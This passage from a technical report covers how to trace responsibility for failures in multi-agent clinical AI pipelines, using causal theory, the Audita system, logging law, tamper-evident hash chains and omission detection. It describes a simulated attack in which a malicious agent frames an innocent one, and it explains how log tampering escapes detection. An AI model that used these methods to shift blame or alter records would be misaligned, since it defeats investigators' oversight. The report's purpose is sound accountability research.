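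*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account. For a failure like the apixaban run, the choice of definition hardly matters, since anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl versions. In more complicated cases, an investigator should state which definition the report uses.

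### Shapley values

The Shapley value, used in an earlier section to divide the cost of shared text, can also divide responsibility. The investigator adds the repairs in every possible order, records how much each repair improves the result, and averages each repair's improvement over all the orders. Each cell below gives the first component's credit, then the second's. The components are the extractor and the checker in the apixaban run, and the dose and interactions components in the other run.

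| Order of repair | Apixaban run | Two-checker run |
|---|---|---|
| First component, then second | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Second component, then first | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Average | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same for both runs, although one needed a single repair and the other needed two. An engineer deciding what to change would therefore learn more from the degrees of responsibility. Shapley values are better suited to dividing a fixed total, because they always add up to the whole improvement.

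In the earlier invented test with 100 patients, giving the notes to the drafter saved 42 more runs, giving them to the checker saved 30, and giving them to both saved 45. Averaging each component's credit over the two possible orders divides the 45 runs between them. If the drafter is counted first, it gets credit for 42 runs and the checker for the remaining 3. If the checker is counted first, it gets 30 and the drafter 15. The averages are 28.5 for the drafter and 16.5 for the checker, which add up to 45.

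Agents make random choices, so Shah estimates Shapley values from repeated runs. One test used an artificial system that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The reported total implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time when Shah's software resampled it, which would make the exact Shapley value 0.455 for each. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for a third step that had no influence. Testing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the total. But the Shapley estimate takes many more reruns, and Shah recommends running it only on demand.

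### Faults that had no effect

In a fixed sequence of stages, two faults can look interchangeable even though only one had an effect. Suppose the drafter was also instructed to give only each drug's current status, so that it would have dropped the restart date even from a complete list. Ignoring the checker, repairing only the extractor or only the drafter would not have prevented the failure. As in the two-checker run, a model with one variable for each fault would give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But only the extractor's fault removed the date, which was already missing when the drafter started.

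In a standard example discussed by Halpern and Pearl, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model records only who threw, both throws are equally causes of the shattering. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. They conclude more generally that to argue that one thing was the cause and not another, an investigator needs a variable that would have had a different value if the other had been the cause.

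For the drafter, that variable is whether it removed a restart date from the text it received. The drafter's recorded input settles this, because it contained no date to remove. With this variable in the model, the extractor's omission is a cause and the drafter's faulty instruction has a degree of 0. (The extractor's own degree can be 1 or 1/2, depending on which imagined situations the investigator allows. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity for Suzy.)

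The team should still repair both instructions. If it repaired only the extractor's, the drafter would receive the date in the next run and leave it out.

### Checks that nobody made

An omission can be an actual cause. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a doctor forgets to treat Billy on Monday and Billy is still ill on Tuesday. The doctor's inaction counts as a cause, as most people would expect. But if the hospital has 100 doctors and the model has a variable for each of them, the inaction of the other 99 also counts, because any of them could have treated Billy.

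A pipeline has the same problem. The drafter, the email software and the ward's printer all "failed" to stop the incomplete summary. It makes sense to include only the checks that somebody had a duty to make. The investigator has to decide this, because it doesn't follow from the formal definition. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sees this as an advantage, since people can then argue openly about which model describes the world better.

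An ordinary log also doesn't show a missing check, because it records only what happened. The hospital could solve this by listing the required checks and logging the status of each one in every run, such as "pharmacist review: required, not done".

### Whether any component broke its instructions

Whether a component caused a failure is a separate question from whether it broke an instruction. In the apixaban run, the extractor and the checker both followed their instructions, but fixing either one would have prevented the failure.

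| Component | Degree of responsibility | Broke its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0 | No |
| Extractor | 1 | No |
| Drafter | 0 | No |
| Checker | 1 | No |

The drafter's degree is 0 because it could not have supplied a date it never received. If the investigator counted guessing the date as something the drafter could have done, the drafter's degree would also be 1.

Since no component broke its instructions, the investigator should look at the people who wrote those instructions. If the model includes their decisions about the extractor's prompt and the checker's input as variables, each decision also has a degree of 1, but that doesn't establish that anyone did anything wrong.

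Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought the live bullets were equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

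An investigator can assess blame by what a person knew or by what they should have known. A doctor who gives a drug without knowing of a dangerous side effect has no blame based on what they knew, but perhaps a great deal based on what they should have known if the side effect is well documented. The designers of the medication list may not have known that notes often contain restart dates, but they could have found out by reading some. To judge this, an investigator needs a record of what the designers had read and tested when they approved the list. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so the degree of blame isn't a moral verdict, and legal liability is a separate question.

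### Audita: automating the analysis

Du and Chen's system, Audita, applies these ideas to groups of AI agents and robots:

1. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends.
2. The operator defines the harmful outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person.
3. The software discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
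4. Among the remaining messages, it looks for the smallest sets whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and calculates degrees of responsibility from their size. Required messages that nobody sent count as possible causes too.
5. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk falls.
6. It checks separately whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and also helped to cause the harm.

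Audita removes messages instead of correcting them, so an agent that faithfully passes on a bad order also counts as a cause. The software labels such agents "conduits".

The separate check on duties protects agents that did nothing wrong. A malicious agent can make its harmful action depend on receiving a routine message from another agent, which makes that message a cause of the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents using this attack and a related one. The targeted agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in every incident, but Audita never classified that agent as culpable.

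The researchers tested Audita on a pipeline that solves school mathematics problems. The pipeline has a planner, three solvers that work in parallel, an aggregator that combines their answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier. They injected faults and measured each method's responsibility error, the distance between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones.

| Method | Responsibility error |
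|---|---|
| Model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Testing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without the check on duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers (deployable version) | 0.159 |

Du and Chen call the last row the deployable version because a working system has no answer key. It does slightly better than the version with the answers because that version counts a wrong answer as a breach even when the solver followed every rule, while the ground truth does not. The difference between the two versions is well within the variation between the three sets of test cases.

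The ground truth is Du and Chen's own definition of responsibility, which gives a degree above zero only to agents that broke a duty. This favours Audita, which checks for broken duties. Without that check, Audita has the same error as testing one step at a time, so its advantage over that method comes from applying the duties that define the right answer. A judge that names one culprit can't match an answer that divides responsibility between two agents. Comparing Audita with a judge that had the same list of duties and could divide responsibility would be more informative. With the smallest model tested, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

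By this definition, a solver and the aggregator were both responsible for nearly all the harmful outcomes in the pipeline. Du and Chen give the share as 95–98%, but their counts for the three sets (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) come to 98%, 91% and 95%. The share is probably high because of the pipeline's design. If the aggregator's rule is a majority vote, for example, one wrong solver can't spoil the answer unless the aggregator also breaks the rule. A pipeline without such a safeguard would have fewer joint failures.

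The other tests used simulated accidents in a robot facility. In 300 of these, the harm came from the environment and no agent was involved. The judge named a culprit in every run, with all three reading procedures, even though its prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita named no culprit, which its rules guarantee when no recorded message leads to the harm. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, and newer ones may answer "NONE" more often.

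Another 74 accidents happened because a supervisor never sent a required order to halt. The judge named an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the supervisor as a candidate. Anyone who uses a model to investigate a failure should therefore list every component and person with a duty, including those that don't appear in the log.

Verdicts also depend heavily on how the duties are defined. When Du and Chen kept the causes fixed and changed only the duty standard, 69.8% of the verdicts on culpability flipped. In the hospital case, no component is culpable if the checker's duty is to compare the draft with the list. If its duty is to stop any summary that omits something the patient needs, the checker is culpable, even though it had no way of seeing the notes. An investigator should state the standard along with the verdict, and use one that was in force before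 the failure, so that no one can choose a standard in order to blame a particular component.

Audita's advantage also depends on being able to rerun the incident. On Who&When's logs, which can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 41% of cases, while the judge did so in 41% to 51%.

### Which problems better logging can cure

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why attributing a failure may not succeed: the record is incomplete, the decisive step is unclear, or the causation is diffuse. Better logging can fix an incomplete record and sometimes clarify the decisive step, but it can't fix diffuse causation.

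An incomplete record can be fixed only for future runs, and only if the log covers every route by which one component can influence another. Du and Chen tested the effect of an incomplete record by moving 31% of the coordination between agents outside it. Audita then missed some of the responsibility but didn't shift any of it onto other agents. In a hospital, a phone call between the ward and the surgical team could have the same effect, because the log would show a decision made in the call without the reason for it.

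When the decisive step is unclear, recording inputs often helps, as the TraceElephant experiments showed, and so does rerunning the pipeline. But some uncertainty remains even when the record is complete, as it is for the apixaban run, where repairing either of two steps would have saved the run. More logging won't show which step was decisive, because that depends on a convention such as choosing the earliest. The investigator can avoid the choice by reporting both steps and their degrees of responsibility.

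In diffuse causation, many reasonable actions add up to harm. Suppose the hospital's pipeline grows to ten stages, each with a time limit of two minutes. In one run every stage takes exactly two minutes, so the summary is ready after 20 minutes, but the patient left after 15. Suppose also that each stage could have finished a minute sooner. Five of them would have had to do so for the summary to be ready in time. Each stage therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/5 and a Shapley value of 1/10, and none of them exceeded its limit. A trace with accurate times would show all this, but it couldn't identify a culprit because no single stage was at fault. The hospital would have to set a limit for the whole run and make somebody responsible for meeting it.

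Diffuse harm is even harder to analyse if it has no clear threshold. Each of 30 small changes to the prompts might make summaries slightly harder to read, until patients start to misunderstand them. Audita can't handle such cases, because it needs an outcome that becomes true at a particular moment. The trace of any one run wouldn't reveal the problem, but a team that had kept old summaries and prompt versions could compare this month's summaries with last year's.

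## What auditability requires in clinical settings

A hospital can compare this month's discharge summaries with last year's only if it has kept last year's summaries and the prompts that produced them. The law partly determines whether it must, or may, keep them. EU and US rules mostly require a record of events and of who used patient data. Standards bodies have defined formats for such records, and researchers have proposed more detailed ones. None of the main rules expressly requires a hospital to keep what one stage of a pipeline passed to the next, although that information showed where the restart date went missing.

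### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If the hospital bought its pipeline from a software company, the company would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. A hospital that built the pipeline itself would normally be both.

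| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 is worded in general terms. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three things the logs must help with: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, following the system's performance after sale (for the provider), and monitoring its operation (for the deployer).

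According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, describes the same six-month minimum for deployers.

It is debatable whether a log of events has to include any texts. An entry such as "extraction finished, 14:02:11" records an event without including any text. A regulator might argue that a log of such entries can't be used to identify the situation in which a restart date disappears, so it doesn't serve the purpose of Article 12 of the Act. For remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, a separate paragraph of Article 12 requires the log to include the input data that led to a match. There is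 no such list for medical systems, so a supplier that logs only events has a reasonable case that it complies.

### Which clinical systems the Act covers, and from when

A clinical system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a regulated product:

| Reason | Clinical examples | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III | Triage of emergency patients; deciding who is eligible for public healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
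| Product under a law listed in Annex I | AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

These dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. The lawmakers postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

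The hospital's pipeline may fall outside both rows. Under EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as informing treatment. Software that only stores or transmits records is not a device. A pipeline that drafts discharge summaries for a doctor to check may or may not be a device, depending largely on what its supplier says it is for. If it isn't a device and its use isn't on the list, Article 12 doesn't apply to it, regardless of how much harm a missing date could do.

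For medical devices, the amendment changed the date when the Act's high-risk requirements apply, but the requirements still apply directly. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, while for products in Section B, lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into the product law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament had proposed moving all the Section A laws to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that the Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices.

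By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that suppliers need not meet the Act's own requirement in full. As long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall, the Commission could relax a device supplier's logging duties under Articles 12 and 19, but this power doesn't cover the hospital's duty to keep logs under Article 26.

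A supplier that put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Somebody will have to judge whether a new language model or a rewritten prompt is a significant change, and a dated record of each component's version would be the main evidence.

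Medical device suppliers preparing for August 2028 can't be sure that Article 12 will apply to them by then, because the EU may change how the AI Act covers devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device laws that, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, would move those laws to Section B. Medical AI would then be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission applied particular ones by a further act. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely kept the original proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Parliament as a whole and the Council still have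 to agree on the reform before it becomes law.

### US rules on privacy, electronic records and devices

The US rules most relevant to a clinical pipeline come from several areas of law, and most of them predate language models.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it calls for | Does it require intermediate outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle patient data for them | Mechanisms to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data | No |
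| Part 11, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on electronic records | Organisations keeping electronic records that FDA rules require, as in drug trials | A time-stamped trail of who created, changed or deleted a record | Only if the output is itself a required record |
| FDA device rules | Mainly device manufacturers | Records of design, complaints and serious incidents | No general duty |
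| Federal certification rule on decision support | Developers who want certification for health-record software | Information about the design and testing of decision-support tools | No |

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't list the fields to log or define "activity", leaving those details to each organisation. A log entry showing that the extractor opened note 12 at 14:02 would help the hospital comply, even if the log didn't include the list that the extractor then wrote. The rule requires organisations to keep their security policies and certain other documents for six years, but gives no separate period for raw logs.

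Part 11 is stricter about changes. A new entry must not obscure the old one, so if a trial worker corrects a dose, an inspector must be able to see both values. But the trail covers the entries and actions of human operators, and an ordinary discharge summary isn't usually a record the FDA requires.

The FDA regulates a pipeline as a device only if it has a medical purpose and no exemption applies. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance encouraging manufacturers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance after release. Guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer could monitor overall accuracy without keeping each stage's output.

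The version of the certification rule that took effect in January 2025 requires more information about the tool than about its individual runs. For predictive tools supplied with certified software, users must have access to 31 pieces of information, such as the intended use and how the developer tested the model. For simpler rule-based alerts, the software must also let users give feedback and export it with the action taken, the user, the date and the place. These feedback records are closer to a log, but they cover only what happens after the pipeline has produced its output.

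Two of these rules may have changed. The US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, and in December 2025 it proposed dropping the requirement to provide information about predictive tools. A hospital should check whether either proposal has become final before relying on the rules as described here.

### FHIR and the draft standard on AI logging

Hospitals exchange much of their data in FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7. FHIR represents each item, such as a patient, a note or a prescription, as a "resource" with defined fields. Two kinds of resource are useful for auditing. An AuditEvent records an operation, such as reading a note, and a Provenance resource records where another resource came from. Simplified examples for the extraction stage might look like this:

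```
AuditEvent
  recorded:   14:02:07
  action:     read
  agent:      extractor, version 2.4
  entity:     note-12, note-15
  outcome:    success

Provenance
  target:     medication-list-88
  recorded:   14:02:11
  agent:      extractor, version 2.4
  entity:     note-12, note-15 (role: source)
```

The AuditEvent shows that the extractor opened the note with the restart date, and the Provenance resource shows that the list came from that note. Both records would look normal in the apixaban run because neither contains the text of the note or the list. The investigator would have to follow the references, which in FHIR can specify the version of the note, and compare the note with the list. That works only if the pipeline saved the list as a resource, and a pipeline could easily hold it in memory and then discard it.

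Laws, contracts and local policy, rather than FHIR itself, mostly determine when a system must create AuditEvent and Provenance resources. A hospital that set up its logging to satisfy privacy rules might have an AuditEvent for every note opened but no Provenance resources.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. It was still a draft in 2025, so a builder should check whether it has been published. Even once published, it would be voluntary. Systems that follow it would be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's AI Act only if European standards bodies adopted it and the EU listed it in its Official Journal.

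### What researchers propose

Ojewale and colleagues propose a much wider record than these rules require. It runs from the model's training data through deployment to incidents and repairs. It includes approvals, waivers and attestations, which are formal statements such as confirmation that a dataset's licence is in order. The entry for each decision records the person responsible, the reason, the systems it applies to and any conditions.

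The trace of the apixaban run couldn't show who had decided to give the checker only the medication list. An approval entry could record, for example, that the head of clinical informatics had approved this because processing the full notes cost too much, and had asked for a review after three months. An investigator would then know whom to ask and whether the review took place.

The researchers also suggest a common core of fields with extra requirements for each sector. In a high-risk sector, for example, the record might have to contain an approval before any deployment. But even this design doesn't put each stage's output in the main log. Their prototype logs hashes of a live system's requests and responses, with the time taken and an optional short preview. Full texts would stay in separate internal logs with stricter access. The researchers leave it to future studies to examine how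 auditors would use such a trail.

*A non-destructive methodological framework for modernizing legacy clinical reporting systems* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to exposing intermediate outputs, in software that reports drug trial results. Yan describes the traceability as a design feature, not as validated compliance.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside copies

After a complaint, a patient's lawyer may suspect that somebody has altered the log. A hash chain makes many alterations detectable. In the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues, each entry's hash, or fingerprint, covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it. A chain of three entries might look like this:

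```
hash = SHA-256(content of this entry + previous hash)

entry  content                              previous hash  hash
1      extractor output "apixaban: held"    GENESIS        7c1e
2      checker verdict "pass"               7c1e           a90d
3      ward clerk released the summary      a90d           3f52
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and GENESIS is a fixed starting value. These hashes are invented and shortened. Real SHA-256 hashes are usually written with 64 characters.

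Suppose someone edits entry 1 to say "apixaban: held, restart day 3", to make it look as if the extractor worked. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets, say, 51b8, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. If the person also replaced the stored hash, entry 2 still refers to 7c1e. Deleting entry 2 would leave entry 3 referring to a hash that no entry has.

Someone who can rewrite the whole file can get round this by recalculating every later hash, which leaves the chain consistent. Removing entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. A chain alone can't show that its last entries are missing, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it can confirm that nobody has truncated the log. The auditor also needs a copy of the latest hash from somewhere else.

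Digital signatures add some protection. The software that writes an entry signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't rebuild the chain with valid signatures. But the organisation that owns the key can, and it may be the party under suspicion in a dispute.

To deal with that problem, the hospital can send its latest hash every hour to an independent timestamping service. If the service holds 3f52 and the hospital's log now ends in a different hash, the auditor can ask for every entry up to 3f52 and check the chain, which will reveal any change to those entries. Entries written since the last copy have no such protection, so shorter intervals between copies leave fewer entries exposed.

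| What happened | Chain alone reveals it | Chain with signatures | Chain with signatures and outside copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited one entry and left the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder without the key rebuilt the chain | No | Yes | Yes |
| The owner of the key rebuilt the chain | No | No | Yes, for entries before the last copy |
| Someone removed the latest entries | No | No | Yes, for entries before the last copy |
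| The software wrote a false entry | No | No | No |
| The software never wrote the entry | No | No | No |

The last two rows matter most for finding a failed component. Suppose the logging code saves the patient's notes before another program shortens them to fit the model's input limit, and the shortening removes the restart date. The log will incorrectly show that the extractor received the date. The investigator will then blame the wrong component, even though the signature is valid and the outside copy matches. To avoid this, the builders have to test the logging, for example by sending known texts through the pipeline and comparing the log with what reached the model.

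Missing log entries are easier to find if there is a separate record of the same events. The hospital can compare the number of logged runs with the number of summaries in its patient records, and the number of logged model calls with the model supplier's bill. If the supplier charged for 1,204 calls and the log contains 1,190, 14 calls are unaccounted for, although the comparison doesn't show what they contained.

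### Keeping traces without exposing patients

The most useful trace for an investigator contains at least one copy of the patient's notes, and often several, each of which could leak. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The amended AI Act states that data protection law still applies to personal data that organisations process to meet the Act's duties. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule covers a trace containing patients' notes just as it covers the notes themselves, so the hospital needs a record of who has opened the trace.

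| Option | How it protects patients | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software removes names, dates and other identifying details before storage | It may remove the detail that went wrong |
| Hashes instead of texts | The log contains only fingerprints | They show whether two texts are identical, but not what either said |
| Separate encrypted storage | The trace contains references to texts in a protected store | Access takes longer, and losing the key destroys the evidence |
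| Access limits | Only a few people can open the texts | The supplier's engineers may have to work through hospital staff |
| Deletion schedule | The texts disappear after a set time | Nobody can examine them after a late complaint |

Redaction hides some faults but not others. One US standard for removing identifying details requires deleting every date connected with the patient, except the year. If the notes say "restart on 14 March" and the software replaces the date with "[date]", an investigator can still tell if the list omits the restart date. But if the extractor had copied the date as 24 March, both texts would say "restart on [date]" and the investigator would miss the mistake. Replacing each date with the number of days since the operation would preserve the difference, though it might not meet the same standard.

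Hashing short text gives less privacy than it seems to. Anyone who suspects that an entry says "apixaban: held" can hash those words and see whether the result matches the logged hash. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. Hashes are most useful when the hospital still has the original text to compare with them.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging information about events rather than raw text, which is sensible for a record that many people will read. For investigating the hospital's pipeline, storing the texts separately in encrypted form probably hinders the investigator least, because the texts survive intact. Access can be strictly limited, and the log should show who opened each text and why. A supplier's engineer without access might still be able to diagnose the problem from a redacted copy, with a hospital employee checking any doubtful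 point against the original.

Deletion takes more planning because erasing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, which looks the same as tampering. Builders can avoid this by putting only a keyed hash of each text in the chain and storing the text elsewhere, so they can later delete the text without breaking the chain. Alternatively, they can encrypt each patient's texts with a separate key and destroy that key. The remaining records may still count as personal data if they can be linked to a patient, so they need a deletion date too.

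The AI Act's six-month minimum is short for a clinical dispute. In England, for example, an adult patient usually has three years to start a negligence claim, from the injury or from when the patient learned of it. A hospital that deleted its texts after six months could comply with the Act but have no texts to examine for most of the claim period. Keeping everything for years, however, creates a large store of sensitive data, most of which nobody will need. One compromise is to keep the texts for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, keep versions, times and hashes for longer, and suspend deletion for a run as soon as anyone reports a problem with it.

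### Who holds which part of the record

A hospital may use a software company's pipeline, which sends its requests to another company's language model. No single organisation then has the whole record.

| Organisation | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The original notes, clinicians' edits, the released summary, incident reports and local approvals | Prompts, intermediate outputs and exact model versions |
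| Software supplier | Prompts, code versions, stage inputs and outputs, and test results | Later edits and what happened to the patient |
| Model supplier | The model version that answered and its own server logs | The purpose of the call and the rest of the run |

In Ojewale and colleagues' clinical example, the supplier's records would show which notes it trained the assistant on and how often the assistant omitted follow-up actions in tests. The hospital's records would show when each ward started using a version and whether clinicians had to review its drafts. An investigator would need the supplier's records to learn whether omissions were a known weakness, and the hospital's to learn whether anyone was supposed to catch them.

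To join these records, all three organisations need to log the same run identifier. They also need clocks that agree, or the order of events will be uncertain. They can do both without showing one another their data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest exchanging signed pointers. Each pointer gives the location of a log, the identifiers of the log and the entry, and a few harmless details such as version numbers and hashes. The software supplier could give the hospital a signed pointer containing the hash of the medication list from run 4471. If the supplier later produced a list in an investigation, the hospital could hash it to check whether it was the same one.

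A pointer shows that a particular text existed, but the investigator has to read the text to see that the date is missing. So someone must have the right to open the supplier's record, and the supplier must have kept it.

The AI Act helps with only part of this, because its logging duties apply only to the provider and the deployer, and only to logs under their control. If the pipeline runs on the software supplier's servers, the hospital may control few of them. The model supplier is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the hospital's system, so these duties don't cover its server logs. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by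 fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from the duty, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if the model is free.

That agreement is between the two suppliers, so the hospital's access depends mainly on its contract with the software supplier. However, the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. In the United States, HIPAA requires contracts with companies that handle patient data on a hospital's behalf, but such a contract can meet the privacy rules without entitling the hospital to a copy of any intermediate output. The hospital should therefore ask for terms that specify which stage outputs the supplier will keep, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over after an incident.

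Differences in retention periods can make it impossible to find which component failed. Suppose the model supplier deletes texts after 30 days, the software supplier after six months and the hospital after three years. If the apixaban patient complains in the eighth month, the investigator will have the notes and the finished summary, but nothing to show whether the extractor or the drafter lost the date. To keep the medication list for longer, the hospital would have to get a copy from the software supplier within the first six months.

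## Reviewing a failure in a clinical pipeline

A clinical review of a faulty discharge summary attends to the patients first and looks for the cause afterwards. The patient who went home with the summary may still be in danger, and other patients may have summaries with the same fault, so the hospital can't wait for its suppliers to hand over their logs before it acts.

### The steps of a review

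1. Protect the patient. A clinician contacts the patient and decides what treatment they need now. Staff also look for other patients with the same fault, and suspend the pipeline if they can't rule out new cases.
2. Preserve the record. The hospital and its suppliers stop any deletion of data about the run and save copies of everything they hold on it.
3. Establish the versions. The reviewers write down which model, prompts, index, code and screen layout the run used, and keep working copies for testing.
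4. Trace the wrong statement to its source. They follow it back until they reach a stage that turned a right input into a wrong output. If something is missing, they follow it forward from the source until it disappears.
5. Test the suspected stages by running them again, with a control.
6. Examine what the clinician saw and changed.
7. Report and correct. The hospital tells the patient, files whatever incident reports the law requires, repairs the pipeline and tests the repair on other patients' notes.

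Repairing the prompt before the second and third steps risks overwriting the version that failed. The role of the doctor who signed the summary comes late in the order because the doctor's name is the easiest to find, and reviewers who start with it may look no further. Once reviewers know what each stage did, they can ask what the doctor could realistically have noticed.

Here is an invented case file for the apixaban run. A family doctor phoned on day 6 because the patient was still not taking the drug.

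| Step | What the record shows | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the patient | The summary went out on day 2 with "apixaban: held" and no restart date; 31 other summaries list a held drug with no plan | Whether it is safe to restart the drug today, and which other patients to call first |
| Preserve the record | The log has entries for all four stages | Whether anything relevant happened outside the log, such as a phone call |
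| Establish the versions | Extractor 2.4, instruction template 7, model release of 2 March | Whether a newer model is an acceptable substitute if the supplier has retired this one |
| Trace the omission | Note 12 has the date, but the list and the draft don't | Whether day 3 was still the surgical team's plan when the patient left |
| Test the stages | The old instruction produced the date in 0 of 20 runs, and one that asks for planned changes in 18 of 20 | Whether to change the instruction, give the checker the notes, or both |
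| Examine the clinician's part | A doctor had the draft open for 40 seconds, didn't open the notes and changed nothing | Whether a careful doctor would have noticed the gap |
| Report and correct | The dates of the call to the patient, the incident report and the new template | Whether the repair is safe enough to release |

The hospital kept the medication lists, so it can quickly search them for other patients with a drug marked as held. The search will miss any drug that the extractor left out altogether, so somebody also has to compare a sample of lists with the notes.

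Reviewers can easily overlook the question about the surgical team's plan. Suppose the wound was still bleeding on day 2 and a surgeon told the ward by phone to delay the restart. The summary would still need a plan, but copying "day 3" from note 12 would have been dangerous. The reviewers have to ask the surgeon, because such a call would not appear in the log.

### Why omissions are hard to trace

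Omissions are harder to trace than false statements because reviewers have no statement to start from. They must first work out which of the hundreds of sentences in a patient's notes the summary should have covered. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that a detector of omissions has no fixed set of claims to verify. They cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five hallucinations (statements with no support in the record). The simple model judges that Fox and colleagues tested performed close to chance on omissions.

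OmitEHR learns which sentences in a patient's notes matter from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were common. GPT-5-mini went through 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions and marked the ones that the doctor's summary reflected. A much smaller model was then trained to predict these marks for new admissions. To check an AI-written summary, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter and uses a language model to check whether the summary covers them. The table compares its average costs and times with those of a version in which GPT-5-mini scores every sentence for importance.

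| Stage | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini scores every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Split the notes into sentences | No model charge, 3.3 s | No model charge, 3.3 s |
| Score each sentence's importance | $0.002, 2.0 s | $0.134, 12.7 s |
| Pick the top 100 | No model charge, 1.0 s | No model charge, 1.0 s |
| Check them against the summary | $0.027, 11.4 s | $0.027, 11.4 s |
| Whole run | $0.029, 17.7 s | $0.161, 28.4 s |

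The saving is about 13 cents a summary. Marking the training sentences cost $678, so a hospital that had to repeat that work would recover the cost after about 5,100 summaries. The real saving may be smaller because the researchers calculated it at full price. The comparison version made about 42 calls per admission, each repeating up to 40,000 characters of the same notes, and a provider might charge its lower cached price for much of that text.

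Two doctors reviewed each method's ten top-ranked suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 suspected omissions, and both confirmed 71, compared with 83 and 17 for the other method. The doctors disagreed on 70 of OmitEHR's suspected omissions, so even specialists often disagree about whether a missing fact matters.

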